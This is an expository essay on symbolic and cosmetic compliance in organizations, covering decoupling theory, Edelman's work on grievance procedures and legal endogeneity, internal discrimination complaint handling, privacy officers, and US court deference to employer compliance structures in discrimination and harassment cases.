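# Symbolic and cosmetic compliance inside organizations

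## What internal compliance structures are and what makes them symbolic

Many laws set goals for organizations without specifying how to meet them. A statute may forbid employers to discriminate, for example, without listing the steps that would count as compliance. Organizations usually respond by appointing a compliance officer, writing a code of conduct, holding training sessions or opening a telephone line for complaints. Courts, regulators and the public often accept these arrangements as evidence that the organization obeys the law, whether or not anyone inside behaves differently. Sociologists and legal scholars study this gap between arrangements and behavior under the names symbolic and cosmetic compliance. Companies that develop advanced AI now have similar arrangements, such as safety teams, review committees and published safety policies.

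A case at Fox News shows the difficulty. *Five Women Reportedly Received $13M for Bill O’Reilly Harassment Claims* (The New Civil Rights Movement, 2017) summarizes an April 2017 *New York Times* report that five women had received about $13 million from the host Bill O'Reilly or his employer over harassment claims. The parent company, 21st Century Fox, answered that no current or former Fox News employee had called its complaint hotline about him, even anonymously. O'Reilly denied the claims and said that no one had complained about him to Human Resources in more than 20 years, according to Business Insider's *Fox News is opening an investigation into accusations of sexual harassment*.

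An outsider can't conclude from a lack of hotline calls alone that a workplace is free of harassment. Employees may not know the number, may think a call would achieve nothing, or may fear retaliation. Dobbin (2018) notes in *The Sorry State of Civil Rights* that most Americans who believe they have suffered discrimination never complain, and that nearly half of those who do complain allege retaliation at work. The reported settlements suggest that people were raising grievances about O'Reilly by some route other than the hotline.

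Quartz's *Corporate sexual harassment hotlines don’t work. They’re not designed to* went further and argued that companies set up such lines mainly as legal cover. The Fox case doesn't establish that much. When Wendy Walsh, a former guest on O'Reilly's program, phoned the hotline that same month, the company did announce an investigation (Fortune, 2017). But Walsh was not an employee, she called with her lawyer, they posted the call on YouTube, and advertisers were leaving the program that week. Ten days after the announcement, O'Reilly was out, following what the company described as a careful review of the allegations (Farber, 2017, *Bill O’Reilly Is Officially Out at Fox News*). It is impossible to tell from these events whether the hotline contributed anything that the publicity alone would not have.

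### The terms

An internal compliance structure is an office, policy, training program, complaint procedure or review body that an organization sets up to meet a legal or public demand. The phrase comes from the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec, who used it more narrowly in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) to mean corporate conduct codes and compliance programs. The Fox hotline fits both definitions.

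A symbolic structure, as the sociologist Lauren Edelman uses the term, is one through which an organization shows that it pays attention to the law. Her book on American civil rights law, *Working Law* (2016), is the main statement of the theory. The term causes confusion because "symbolic" ordinarily means "empty", while a symbolic structure in Edelman's sense may work perfectly well. For example, an anti-harassment policy that managers enforce displays a commitment and also protects people. A structure that only displays a commitment is "merely symbolic". *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on the book, names the conditions under which symbolic structures might be effective as a question for future research. Dobbin, reviewing the book, grants that symbolic equal-opportunity measures sometimes do promote opportunity, but complains that employers keep them because they help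 in court.

A structure is substantive if it changes decisions or conduct in the direction the rule intends. A hotline can therefore be both symbolic and substantive, and most of the interesting disputes are about whether a particular symbolic structure is also substantive.

A compliance program is cosmetic if it lowers an organization's legal or reputational exposure without reducing misconduct. The definition depends only on the program's effects, so even a program that a conscientious manager designed is cosmetic if it wins the company leniency but doesn't reduce misconduct.

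### Decoupling

The idea that an organization's formal structure can differ from its daily work is older than most of the compliance industry. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, started from the findings of researchers who went inside organizations. These researchers kept finding that people broke the rules, decisions went unimplemented, and evaluation was too vague to guide the work. The findings conflicted with the prevailing theory in sociology, which held that organizations acquire departments, job titles and written procedures because these are the most efficient way to coordinate complicated work. If formal structure coordinates so little, there must be another reason organizations have so much of it.

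Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy. Courts, professions, schools and the public expect a responsible organization to have certain parts, such as a personnel department, a safety program or a research unit. Meyer and Rowan called these expectations myths, meaning that people take them for granted without checking their effect on results, not that they are false. An organization that lacks the expected parts looks negligent and can face lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and lost funding. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which a building's owner needs whether or not anyone enforces the ban, because without it the owner could be accused of negligence or the state could even close the building. Another is the economic forecast that no one in the firm reads or believes. It reassures investors before a plan begins, and if the plan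 fails, managers can cite it as proof that they acted prudently.

Trouble starts when the adopted structure meets the work. General rules fit particular situations badly, and rules that come from different quarters contradict each other. An organization could refuse the structure, but then it gives up the support that the structure brings. It could admit openly that the structure doesn't fit, or promise to reform it, and either course concedes that the present arrangement is defective. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations dependent on outside approval tend to do something else, which they named decoupling: they keep the structure and let the work go its own way. In practice this means that

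- managers delegate the activity to professionals and don't look closely at it;
- goals become vague, or shift from results to procedures (hospitals treat patients, whether or not they cure them);
- data on performance disappear or never get collected;
- inspection turns into a ceremony.

Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government offices also accept credentials and stated goals at face value, since a relationship based on categories is more stable than one based on inspection. Meyer and Rowan called the confidence that people show in the structure "in no way fraudulent" and noted that those who show it often work hard behind the scenes to keep things running. They declined to say whether decoupled organizations leave society worse off.

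They observe that decoupling is easier where outsiders can't judge the product. A buyer or a government can inspect and discredit a car much more easily than a high school graduate. Compliance is probably even harder to judge than schooling, because its product is violations that did not occur.

Meyer and Rowan's article supports its argument with illustrations and ends by proposing studies that others might carry out. *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, by Westphal and Zajac, provides data on one case. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations were under pressure to show that they had their executives under control, and one accepted way was to adopt a program for buying back the company's own shares. Westphal and Zajac followed such programs over six years to study why some firms bought back shares while others formally adopted a program but let their actual investments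 diverge from it.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that scholars had focused on this kind of gap and overlooked another. They distinguished policy–practice decoupling, in which an organization does not carry out its policy, from means–ends decoupling, in which it carries out the policy faithfully but the policy does not achieve its purpose. Diversity training is a plausible example of the second. Krawiec cites an estimate that American companies spent $200 million to $300 million a year on it, with "mixed results or even failure". The companies held the training, but it often did not produce the intended result. According to Dobbin, an employer may promote men at twice the rate of women and still satisfy a judge, so long as it mandates diversity training and records yearly performance ratings.

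The distinction affects what an auditor can detect. An auditor with a checklist can discover that a company never bought the shares it said it would buy, but will find nothing wrong with a course that every employee attends and that changes nobody's conduct. Bromley and Powell think that the gap between means and ends is now the more common and more consequential one, because pressure on organizations to do what their policies promise has grown. They base this judgment on a review of existing research, and no one has counted the two kinds of gap across organizations. They argue that the gap between means and ends leads organizations to add internal structures to monitor activities whose effects they can't see, to reform themselves perpetually, and often to divert resources from their core goals. In later work on corporate social responsibility, *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*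 (2024) calls on researchers to study what companies' programs do to the environment and society, as well as whether companies implement them.

The hotline at Fox could be an example of either kind of gap. If no one had answered calls, the gap would have been between policy and practice. But someone took Walsh's call and an inquiry followed, so if the hotline failed, it more likely failed as a means, in that it operated but the people it was meant for did not use it.

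### Sincere mistake or strategy

The literature has two main explanations for why an organization would build and keep a structure that does not work. They differ over what the people in charge know and want.

In Edelman's account, compliance can become symbolic without bad intentions, and people may believe at each step that they are complying. Managers and personnel specialists face a legal duty that nobody has spelled out. They respond with tools they already use, such as written procedures, evaluations and training, and shape these to fit the ordinary aims of management. Other organizations copy the resulting practices, which come to look like what the law requires, and eventually judges treat them that way too. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) traced that last step through 1,024 court opinions. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* sums up the driving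 forces as legitimacy and meaning, which produce practices that appear to prohibit discrimination but do little about it.

Dobbin reads the same book more suspiciously. In his summary, executives may set up elaborate structures with no intention of changing how they hire or promote, and they know full well that such structures will serve most legal purposes. Human resources managers exaggerated the legal risk to get firms to adopt their measures. So even Edelman's theory allows for some calculation, and it differs from the strategic account in emphasis as much as in kind.

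The strategic account comes from scholars of corporate crime and liability. *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (Laufer, 1999) compares compliance to an insurance policy. American law can hold a company criminally liable for what its employees do. The federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 gave companies strong reasons to shift that liability onto lower-level employees, since both the company's culpability and the quality of its compliance program depend, in Laufer's reading, on whether top management was involved in the offense. A company therefore buys as much compliance as it needs to shift blame to a "wayward" employee, and its lawyers may even help prosecutors build the case against that employee. Because the company no longer bears the loss, it has less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard, and the paradox in Laufer's title is that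 a policy meant to encourage care can reduce it.

Krawiec added that the outward marks of a good program are easy to copy, and that courts and regulators have trouble telling a copy from a real program, particularly after a violation has come to light. She supposed that most managers are genuinely committed to preventing violations. Her argument requires only that misconduct is profitable for a minority of firms and that authorities can't identify them.

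These accounts lead to different expectations. If Laufer and Krawiec are right, firms should build the features that prosecutors and judges look for, stop spending once leniency is secure, and soon change their programs when the legal reward changes. A regulator that could observe program quality directly would remove much of the problem. If Edelman is right, compliance structures should spread even to organizations that face little risk of a lawsuit, because peers and professionals consider them proper, and the people who run them should mostly believe in them. Threats against bad faith should then accomplish little because there would be little of it, and better measurement would help only if someone were willing to act on disappointing results.

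Both accounts, though, predict the same observable pattern of many structures, weak effects, and little interest in measuring those effects. An observer cannot tell which account is correct by finding a useless hotline or by meeting a compliance officer who plainly means well, since a cynical company also has good reason to hire such a person.

The most direct evidence on motive comes from inside firms, and it supports both sides. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people in and around 17 multinational corporations. Companies under identical outside pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. A sample of 17 companies is enough to show that both happen, but too small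 to establish how often.

Motive matters for the choice of remedy, but a judge or regulator can seldom observe it. It is easier to investigate how vague laws give rise to these structures and what happens to the law's meaning in the process. It is also easier to investigate why courts, prosecutors and regulators give credit for structures whose quality they have not examined, and whether the structures change what people in the organization do.

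## How vague laws produce compliance offices that reinterpret the law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress did not clearly define discrimination, so employers had to work out for themselves what the word meant and how to measure compliance, as the podcast Talking About Organizations explains in *Organizations and Law*. In 1965 employers could be sure that refusing outright to hire black workers was illegal. It was less clear whether they could require a high school diploma for a job that didn't need one, when far fewer black than white applicants had finished high school. The Supreme Court did not settle the question until 1971, when it ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* that they could not.

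Enforcement was also weak. The Act created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which could only negotiate with employers until Congress let it sue them in 1972. A 1965 executive order placed firmer demands on companies that sold to the federal government. Those with contracts of $50,000 or more had to write an affirmative action plan, and officials could audit them.

Edelman argued that a vague and weakly enforced law leads employers to create visible structures that look fair. After the sit-ins and marches of the early 1960s, an employer that openly ignored the new law risked its standing with workers, officials and the public, whatever the odds of a lawsuit. It also wanted to go on running its business much as before. Such a structure served both purposes, and since the law didn't spell out what compliance required, it was hard to show that the structure fell short.

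### How professionals described the danger

Most executives probably learned about the new law from their personnel managers and lawyers rather than from the statute. *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (Edelman, 1990) describes how ideas about compliance spread among these professionals through journals, conferences, workshops and personnel managers who changed jobs. Edelman quotes a 1982 *Harvard Business Review* article in which David Ewing recommended that companies give employees an internal hearing. He called the out-of-pocket costs "peanuts" and thought the only real drawback was supervisors' wounded pride. He also reported that attorneys believed that if an employee had already lost a fair internal hearing, the company could use that fact in court. A 1969 article had promoted grievance procedures as a way to keep unions out. A personnel manager could therefore offer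 the same procedure to a boss who cared about fairness and to one who cared only about lawsuits or unions.

Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992), in *Professional Construction of Law*, compared the actual threat of wrongful discharge suits with the accounts that personnel and law journals gave employers. American employers could traditionally fire people without giving a reason, but courts in some states had begun to make exceptions. Under one of these, the implied contract theory, a fired employee could sue if the employer had in effect promised, for example in a handbook, to dismiss people only for good cause. The researchers found that the journals exaggerated the threat from these suits.

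Both professions stood to gain from the exaggeration, though they may have believed it. A personnel manager who can name a legal danger and offer a remedy has a better claim on the budget, and a lawyer who does so has a better chance of finding clients. But a large verdict against an employer makes a better article than a case the employer wins quietly, so someone who relied on the journals could be sincerely alarmed. The study shows that the advice was exaggerated, but it doesn't show that employers were foolish to take it. An employer might reasonably pay to avoid a rare but ruinous verdict even if the average cost of such suits is small. The study bears on Title VII only by analogy, though many of the same professionals advised employers on both subjects.

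### How the structures spread

None of the civil rights laws or guidelines required employers to set up grievance procedures for nonunion employees, so a direct legal command can't explain their spread. Edelman focused on these procedures in her 1990 study because she regarded the right to appeal a manager's decision as the clearest form of due process at work. Researchers picked 52 organizations from the San Francisco Bay Area yellow pages, including 15 government agencies and 37 private firms, and interviewed their personnel directors about when each procedure began. The organizations had from 30 to more than 100,000 employees. Edelman counted only written policies under which at least two higher levels of management could review a decision. This excluded the traditional "open door" policy, which lets an employee talk to a manager but doesn't provide for anyone to overrule a manager's decision.

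| Period | Organizations creating their first procedure | Procedures created |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 to 1964 | 9 | 10 |
| 1964 to 1975 | 7 | 8 |
| 1975 to 1983 | 16 | 25 |

By 1983, 34 of the 52 organizations had at least one procedure, including two organizations whose procedures nobody could date. Of the 52, 47 existed before 1964.

To analyze the timing, Edelman estimated the rate at which organizations adopted procedures at each moment. In the simplest model this rate depends only on an organization's characteristics:

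r(t) = exp(BX)

Here X stands for characteristics such as size, and B for the weight of each. The rival model lets the rate also grow with calendar time t:

r(t) = exp(BX) · exp(Ct)

If C is greater than zero, adoption speeds up exponentially, as expected if each organization that adopts a procedure makes the next more likely to follow. The second model fit the years 1964 to 1983 much better (chi-square improvement of 38.7, one degree of freedom, p < .001).

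Edelman interprets this as diffusion. In her account, early adopters copied the legal system's idea of due process, and later ones copied the early adopters because an employer without a procedure looked worse as more of its peers had one. The curve alone can't establish diffusion, because any pressure that grew steadily over the same years would produce a similar curve. For example, wrongful discharge suits were becoming more of a concern toward the end of the period, when most of the procedures appeared.

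The differences between organizations are better evidence that the law mattered. Private firms that earned at least a tenth of their income from federal contracts adopted procedures at 3.2 times the rate of other private firms. These were the firms that civil rights officials could audit and that had government business to lose. Government ties also had most of their influence in the decade after the Civil Rights Act, when public support for civil rights was strongest. However, only eight procedures date from that decade, and the contrast with the following years is significant only at the 10 percent level.

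Personnel offices seem to have helped spread grievance procedures. Between 1964 and 1975, organizations with government ties created such offices at more than three times the rate of other private firms. After 1975, organizations that had created new personnel offices were more likely to adopt grievance procedures. Edelman suggests that organizations learned through these offices how others were responding to the law, and that the staff became advocates for employee rights inside the firm. They did so partly because they believed in due process and partly to secure their own positions.

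The personnel directors could give a reason for only 22 of the 45 procedures. They cited public ideas of fairness as a main reason for ten of these and legal concerns, such as avoiding lawsuits, for eleven. That they did not know why the rest existed fits poorly with the idea that organizations adopt such procedures as a calculated way to protect themselves legally, although a director who arrived years later may never have been told the original reasons. Several directors also volunteered that employees rarely used the procedures. Edelman did not collect systematic data on use, so her study shows how the structures spread but not whether they benefited anyone.

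The Bay Area study also covers little about offices and rules devoted specifically to discrimination. Edelman examined these in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), using a national survey of 346 organizations and the same kind of timing analysis to model when employers created equal-opportunity offices and antidiscrimination rules. These structures multiplied after the 1964 Act, and organizations more exposed to government and public scrutiny tended to adopt them sooner. The sample is much larger than the Bay Area one and covers the whole country, so the pattern is unlikely to be local. Edelman concluded that three features of a law encourage this response: it is ambiguous about what compliance means, it emphasizes procedures over results, and the state enforces it weakly.

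In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger asked how the grievance procedure became the accepted way to comply with equal-opportunity law. They called it a "rational myth", adapting Meyer and Rowan's term for a practice that people assume is effective without checking. The personnel profession told employers that a procedure modeled on the courts would satisfy the law and keep disputes out of court, and employers adopted it on that advice. The advice was doubtful when the first employers followed it, but courts then began to treat such procedures as evidence of fair treatment. Adopting one therefore became a sensible legal decision, even if the procedure itself had not improved.

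### Inside the complaint office

In *Employers' Handling of Discrimination Complaints* (1991), Edelman, Erlanger and Lande interviewed the people who decided internal discrimination complaints at ten large employers in a midwestern state, including a bank, two hospitals and a bottling company. They published their analysis in 1993 as *Internal Dispute Resolution*. Nine of the ten complaint handlers said that avoiding litigation was a major reason for having a complaint procedure. All ten also said that attention to equal opportunity was simply good management.

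American courts use two main tests for discrimination. Under the first, disparate treatment, an employer breaks the law if it treats someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex. Under the second, disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be illegal if it excludes one group disproportionately and the business doesn't need it, as with the diploma requirement in *Griggs*. The ten handlers instead asked whether the company had treated the employee fairly, and none used either test to reach a decision. Most took fairness to mean things like consistent treatment, advance notice of the rules and a chance to be heard. Only three said it meant consistency with the law.

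Edelman calls this recasting of legal duties as ordinary management problems the managerialization of law. One complaint in the interviews alleged sexual harassment by a male colleague. A court would have asked whether he treated women worse because they were women. The handler instead looked at how the group worked together and concluded that harassment "had nothing to do with it", because the man "was putting down everybody". The organization treated the complaint as a teamwork problem and had a psychologist teach the group to work as a team.

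Another handler described how a discrimination claim becomes a personality conflict. An employee may think the problem is race or sex discrimination, he said, when "it is strictly a personality clash between the two of them". The usual remedy was to transfer an employee within the company so that the two people's "paths don't cross". In these cases the handler usually assigned no fault and disciplined no one.

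The handlers may have been right about both problems. Title VII covers treatment because of sex, and a man who is equally unpleasant to everyone may not be violating it. But if the man in the first case was harsher to women, team training might improve his manners without giving the woman who complained a finding that he had harassed her. If she had lost a promotion over it, she would get no money, since none of the ten employers ever paid monetary awards. If the handler had instead called it a personality clash and moved her, the man would be free to treat her replacement the same way. When the next woman complained, the handler would have no earlier decision on whether conduct like his counted as discrimination.

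Much of this loss occurs even when the handler finds discrimination. One handler described firing a man for sexual harassment and, to protect his privacy, telling the other employees only that he no longer worked there. The handlers also worried that people they disciplined might sue for slander. Courts, by contrast, announce their findings, and other workers can cite them in later suits and negotiations. Edelman and colleagues argue that when decisions are private, each employee has to renegotiate the meaning of discrimination.

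Discipline varied widely between organizations. In one, three of ten cases ended with a dismissal. In another, only five of ninety cases led to discipline, and two of those were dismissals. A third organization resolved about three-quarters of its cases with an apology. These figures don't show which offices were too lenient, because the complaints may have differed in seriousness.

A more basic limitation, which Edelman and colleagues acknowledge, is that they had no independent way to determine which complaints involved discrimination, so they couldn't say how often handlers mislabeled it. They also interviewed only the handlers, who had reason to present their work favorably, not the employees who had complained. The study still makes the mechanism of relabeling quite believable.

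### What employees gain from a managerial approach

A complaint handler who ignores legal tests can also help people whom the law would not. In court, an employee gets nothing without winning or settling, but the handlers could act whether or not anyone had broken the law. In one case, a disabled employee complained that the company had not provided an accommodation. The handler found that managers had assigned work poorly to everyone in the area, and that this employee was only the extreme example. Fixing the general problem would help the employee and the coworkers, even if no court would have called it discrimination.

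The internal procedures were also quick and informal. Six of the ten handlers said they usually finished a case within two weeks. They accepted hearsay, although they gave it less weight, and two said they acted as if the employer had the burden of proof, which in court would fall mostly on the employee. At eight of the organizations, the employee could choose mediation over a formal investigation, and five offered informal counseling to people who were unsure whether to complain.

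Going to court was not a promising alternative for most people, either. Edelman and colleagues cite a study in which plaintiffs won only 21 percent of federal job discrimination cases from 1978 to 1985. In an earlier survey, just 29 percent of those who reported job discrimination took any action. For a typical employee, then, the realistic alternative to an internal complaint was probably to do nothing or quit.

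Handling complaints internally still raises concerns. The employer writes the rules and judges a dispute to which it could later be a party. Four of the ten organizations required a signed complaint before they would investigate, and several complaint handlers said employees were afraid to sign one. Lawyers seldom took part. An employee with a strong claim may settle for an apology because no one has told her she could ask for back pay.

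Whether employees are better off with an internal complaint handler depends largely on which employees one counts. An employee with a weak legal claim, or one who mainly wants the trouble to stop and to keep her job, often is, while one with a strong claim may be worse off. When real discrimination ends in a private arrangement, employees who never complain lose however the complainant fares, because there is no public ruling to deter further discrimination. *Internal Dispute Resolution* grants that bringing law into management may extend the law's reach, but warns that it may also weaken legal rights by taking the politics out of discrimination.

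### Personnel managers as inventors

The sociologist Frank Dobbin, who read Edelman's theory more suspiciously than she did, covers much of the same history but focuses on different people. He took part in the early stages of the Stanford project that produced Edelman's 1990 data. In *Inventing Equal Opportunity* (2009), he argued that personnel experts, more than Congress or the courts, decided what equal opportunity would mean in American companies. They started with federal contractors in the early 1960s, before the Civil Rights Act. They recommended measures their profession already knew, such as job descriptions, formal promotion rules, performance evaluations and training, and presented them as protection against discrimination claims. When the Reagan administration weakened enforcement in the 1980s, they kept many of the programs by renaming them diversity management and arguing that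 they were good for business.

In *The Strength of a Weak State* (1998), which followed 279 organizations, Dobbin and Sutton had found statistical support for part of this account. They argued that vague and changing federal rules led employers to create specialist offices for equal opportunity, safety and benefits. Over time, managers stopped connecting these offices with the law and came to defend them on economic grounds. This could explain why so many of Edelman's personnel directors could not say why their grievance procedures existed.

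The two accounts overlap, since Edelman also described the personnel profession as the "engine" of diffusion, but they disagree about where the designs came from. Edelman argued that employers imitated the public legal order, modeling grievance procedures on courts, while Dobbin argued that personnel managers mostly reused practices they already had. The history of grievance procedures gives Dobbin some support. Employers set up early ones during the First World War, in company-run unions meant to quiet labor unrest, and independent unions later bargained for them across much of industry, so a personnel manager in 1970 already had a model outside public law. But Edelman found that the unionized share of an organization's workforce had no significant effect on how fast it adopted a nonunion procedure, and only two of her respondents described theirs as a copy of the union's.

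Edelman's theory seems better suited to complaint procedures, which resemble courts, and Dobbin's to performance ratings and training, which don't. If employers imitate the law, as in Edelman's theory, a different law should bring different structures, but if they rely on the professionals they already employ, as in Dobbin's, they will tend to get familiar structures with new labels, whatever problem the law was meant to solve. Who those professionals are and what they know also matters more in Dobbin's account, because they can choose among measures, some of which may work much better than others.

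### Privacy offices

Data privacy law is a good test of whether the theory applies beyond employment law, because it concerns customers and developed decades later. The legal scholar Ari Waldman argued in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that legal endogeneity was already under way in this field. Privacy laws use broad terms such as "reasonable" security, and companies leave the interpretation to privacy officers, who pass much of it on to colleagues, outside lawyers and firms that sell compliance software. These people tend to see privacy as a risk to the company, from fines or bad publicity, more than to the people whose data it holds. They produce policies, assessments and records that the company can show to a regulator. Waldman worries that this documentation takes the place of limits on what the company collects and does with the data.

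Most of the steps match the civil rights story, including the professionals who sell a remedy for legal danger. But employers built grievance procedures even though Title VII did not mention them, whereas privacy law can require specific compliance structures. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer and to assess the impact of risky data processing. It also allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Companies therefore have less need to invent compliance structures, but they can still decide what an assessment should contain and whether it can stop a product. If Waldman is right, neither a more detailed law nor a larger fine prevents managerialization by itself.

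Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found privacy officers with more influence. Their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) draws on interviews with leading chief privacy officers and describes some who pushed their companies to consider privacy when designing new products. Bamberger and Mulligan thought ambiguity in American law had helped these officers, because companies needed someone with the standing to judge what regulators and customers would expect next. On this view, a vague law can strengthen the people inside a firm who take the law's purpose seriously, as long as an active regulator keeps the outcome uncertain.

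Waldman studied the engineers and other technologists who designed the products. In *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he reported that they thought about privacy narrowly and that it barely entered into their work. This doesn't necessarily conflict with what Bamberger and Mulligan found. They selected officers with a reputation for leadership, and a chief privacy officer may sincerely describe a commitment that never reaches the people who build the product.

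## How courts came to accept compliance structures as evidence

Once many American employers had antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluation systems, their lawyers began to cite these measures in court as evidence that the employer had obeyed the law, although no equal-employment statute required them. In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) suggest that judges were receptive because most federal judges had helped to run organizations or had represented large ones as lawyers. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) argues that the idea that such measures show compliance also influenced employees' lawyers. A lawyer who thinks that failing to use a grievance procedure ruins an employee's case may advise the employee not to sue.

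Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity because courts come to draw the meaning of the law from the practices of the organizations it regulates. Courts came to consider compliance structures mainly when applying the rules for proving an employer's motive and, later, a defense the Supreme Court created for harassment cases.

### Proving a motive

Most discrimination suits allege disparate treatment, so the employee has to prove the employer's motive. Managers seldom admit to a discriminatory one. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court set out a way to prove it from circumstances. Percy Green, a black mechanic, had protested against the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas after it laid him off. When he later applied for a mechanic's job there, the company turned him down and kept looking for mechanics. The Court's method has three steps:

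1. The employee shows facts that make discrimination plausible. Green could show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he was qualified, and that the company rejected him and went on looking.
2. The employer states a legitimate reason for its decision. McDonnell Douglas cited Green's part in an illegal protest that blocked roads to its plant.
3. The employee tries to show that this reason is a pretext.

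The Court added in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) that the employer need not prove its stated reason was the real one. The burden of persuading the court stays with the employee throughout.

Compliance structures matter at the second and third steps. A company's claim that it fired someone for poor work is more believable if it can produce low ratings and a series of written warnings. Such records can be good evidence, particularly if the company treated everyone with the same ratings the same way. But a manager who wants to fire a worker because of the worker's race can also create a record of low ratings and written warnings. To tell the two situations apart, a judge has to examine how the company used the procedure.

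Courts were somewhat inclined not to question compliance structures. In *Furnco Construction v. Waters* (1978), the Supreme Court reasoned that people usually don't act arbitrarily, "especially in a business setting". Krieger and colleagues think that judges extended this presumption to formal structures. In their account, a judge assumes that an employer with formal procedures is rational and fair, and that such an employer wouldn't discriminate. The judge then concludes that this employer didn't discriminate, perhaps without noticing that this is an inference.

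One example is *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984). A trial judge had found that the hospital used a layoff as a pretext for race discrimination. A federal appeals court overturned the finding, partly because the employee had not used the hospital's grievance procedure, even though the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". The appeals court also didn't ask whether the layoff was real, although the employee was the only person who lost his job in it.

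In *Lacy v. Ameritech* (1988), the employer had used a formal rating system to decide whom to lay off. The employee offered examples of white workers who had fared better under it, and showed that the company had changed the system partway through and had ranked him far too low on one criterion. The court dismissed all of this evidence as irrelevant and found the system adequate.

Other judges examined what an employer's rule said and how the employer had applied it. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a company said that it had denied a woman a promotion under its rule against employing relatives, because her husband also worked there. The court read the rule and found that her promotion would not have broken it. The company had also ignored the rule for many male applicants whose wives worked there, and it never mentioned the rule to her until she complained. The court ruled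 in her favor. In *Schartz v. Unified School District No. 512* (1997), a court also examined how a school district had applied its discipline policy to a teacher, but it found that the district had followed the policy properly and ruled for the district.

### The defense against harassment claims

In harassment cases, the Supreme Court at first refused to treat a policy as a sufficient defense. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), a bank argued that it wasn't liable for a supervisor's harassment because it had a policy against discrimination and a grievance procedure that the employee never used. The Court disagreed that these facts alone protected the bank. The policy didn't mention sexual harassment, and the procedure apparently required the employee to complain first to her supervisor, the man she accused.

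Twelve years later the Court gave employers a defense. It decided *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* on the same day in June 1998. Under these rulings an employer is automatically liable if a supervisor's harassment ends in a tangible job action such as dismissal or demotion. If there was no such action, the employer can escape liability by proving two things:

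- it used reasonable care to prevent harassment and to correct it promptly;
- the employee unreasonably failed to use the employer's procedures or to avoid harm in some other way.

The Court said that the law doesn't always require a written policy with a complaint procedure, but that a court may consider whether the employer needed one. It also said that proof that an employee unreasonably failed to use a complaint procedure will normally satisfy the second requirement. The following year, in *Kolstad v. American Dental Association*, it added that an employer that makes good-faith efforts to comply with Title VII need not pay punitive damages when its managers discriminate in violation of its policy.

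None of this required judges to accept a policy at face value. Boca Raton lost despite having a harassment policy because it had never distributed the policy to its beach lifeguards, and the policy did not assure them that they could bypass a harassing supervisor. Some lower courts nonetheless readily inferred reasonable care from the existence of a policy. In *Barrett v. Applied Radiant Energy* (2001), a federal appeals court called the distribution of an antiharassment policy "compelling proof" of reasonable care. An employee could rebut that proof only by showing that the employer had adopted or run the policy in bad faith, or that the policy was otherwise defective.

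*Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000) shows how little a court could require of a company's harassment policy. An employee sued, alleging that her supervisor had harassed her. The policy told her to report first to that same supervisor and did not promise to protect people who complained from retaliation. She testified that she and several coworkers had been too afraid to use it, and she pointed out that it fell short of Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) guidelines. According to Krieger and colleagues, the court acknowledged the flaw in the reporting route but called the guidelines nonbinding and the fears "conclusory". It ruled for the company, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

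Baccarat's reporting route had the same flaw that had counted against the bank in *Meritor*. The ruling makes the defense easy to win, even if the judge did consider the policy's quality and simply set a low standard. The employer proves its care by distributing the policy, then proves the employee's failure to use it by pointing to her silence. If she kept silent because the policy was bad, its worst feature helps the employer meet the second requirement.

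### Counting deference

Edelman and colleagues drew their 1,024 opinions at random to avoid picking out a few bad rulings from thousands. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for every federal opinion from 1965 to 1999 under five civil rights statutes, including Title VII and the laws on age discrimination and equal pay. They found 34,578 opinions from district courts, which hold trials, and 16,604 from circuit courts, which hear appeals. They sorted each set by date and took every fiftieth opinion, which gave them 692 from the district courts and 332 from the circuit courts. If an opinion did not decide the merits of a claim, they took the next one that did. They left out the Supreme Court, whose rulings affect all later cases.

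Law students who had taken a course on employment discrimination, and had at least 100 hours of training for the task, read every opinion. They looked for 45 types of structure in three groups: compliance structures such as antidiscrimination policies, personnel policies such as handbooks and discipline systems, and business practices such as layoff plans. For each structure they recorded how far the judge had gone with it:

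| Stage | What the judge does |
|---|---|
| Reference | Mentions the structure |
| Relevance | Treats the structure as bearing on whether the employer discriminated |
| Deference | Infers from the structure that the employer did not discriminate, without really examining its quality |

The coders counted a judge as deferring if the judge never asked about a structure's quality (as in *Grubb*), called the structure adequate while reciting facts that plainly showed otherwise (as in *Lacy*), or admitted its defects and relied on it anyway. Two coders had to agree independently before an opinion counted as giving only lip service to adequacy. They did not count deference if the judge offered even a brief or weak analysis of the structure.

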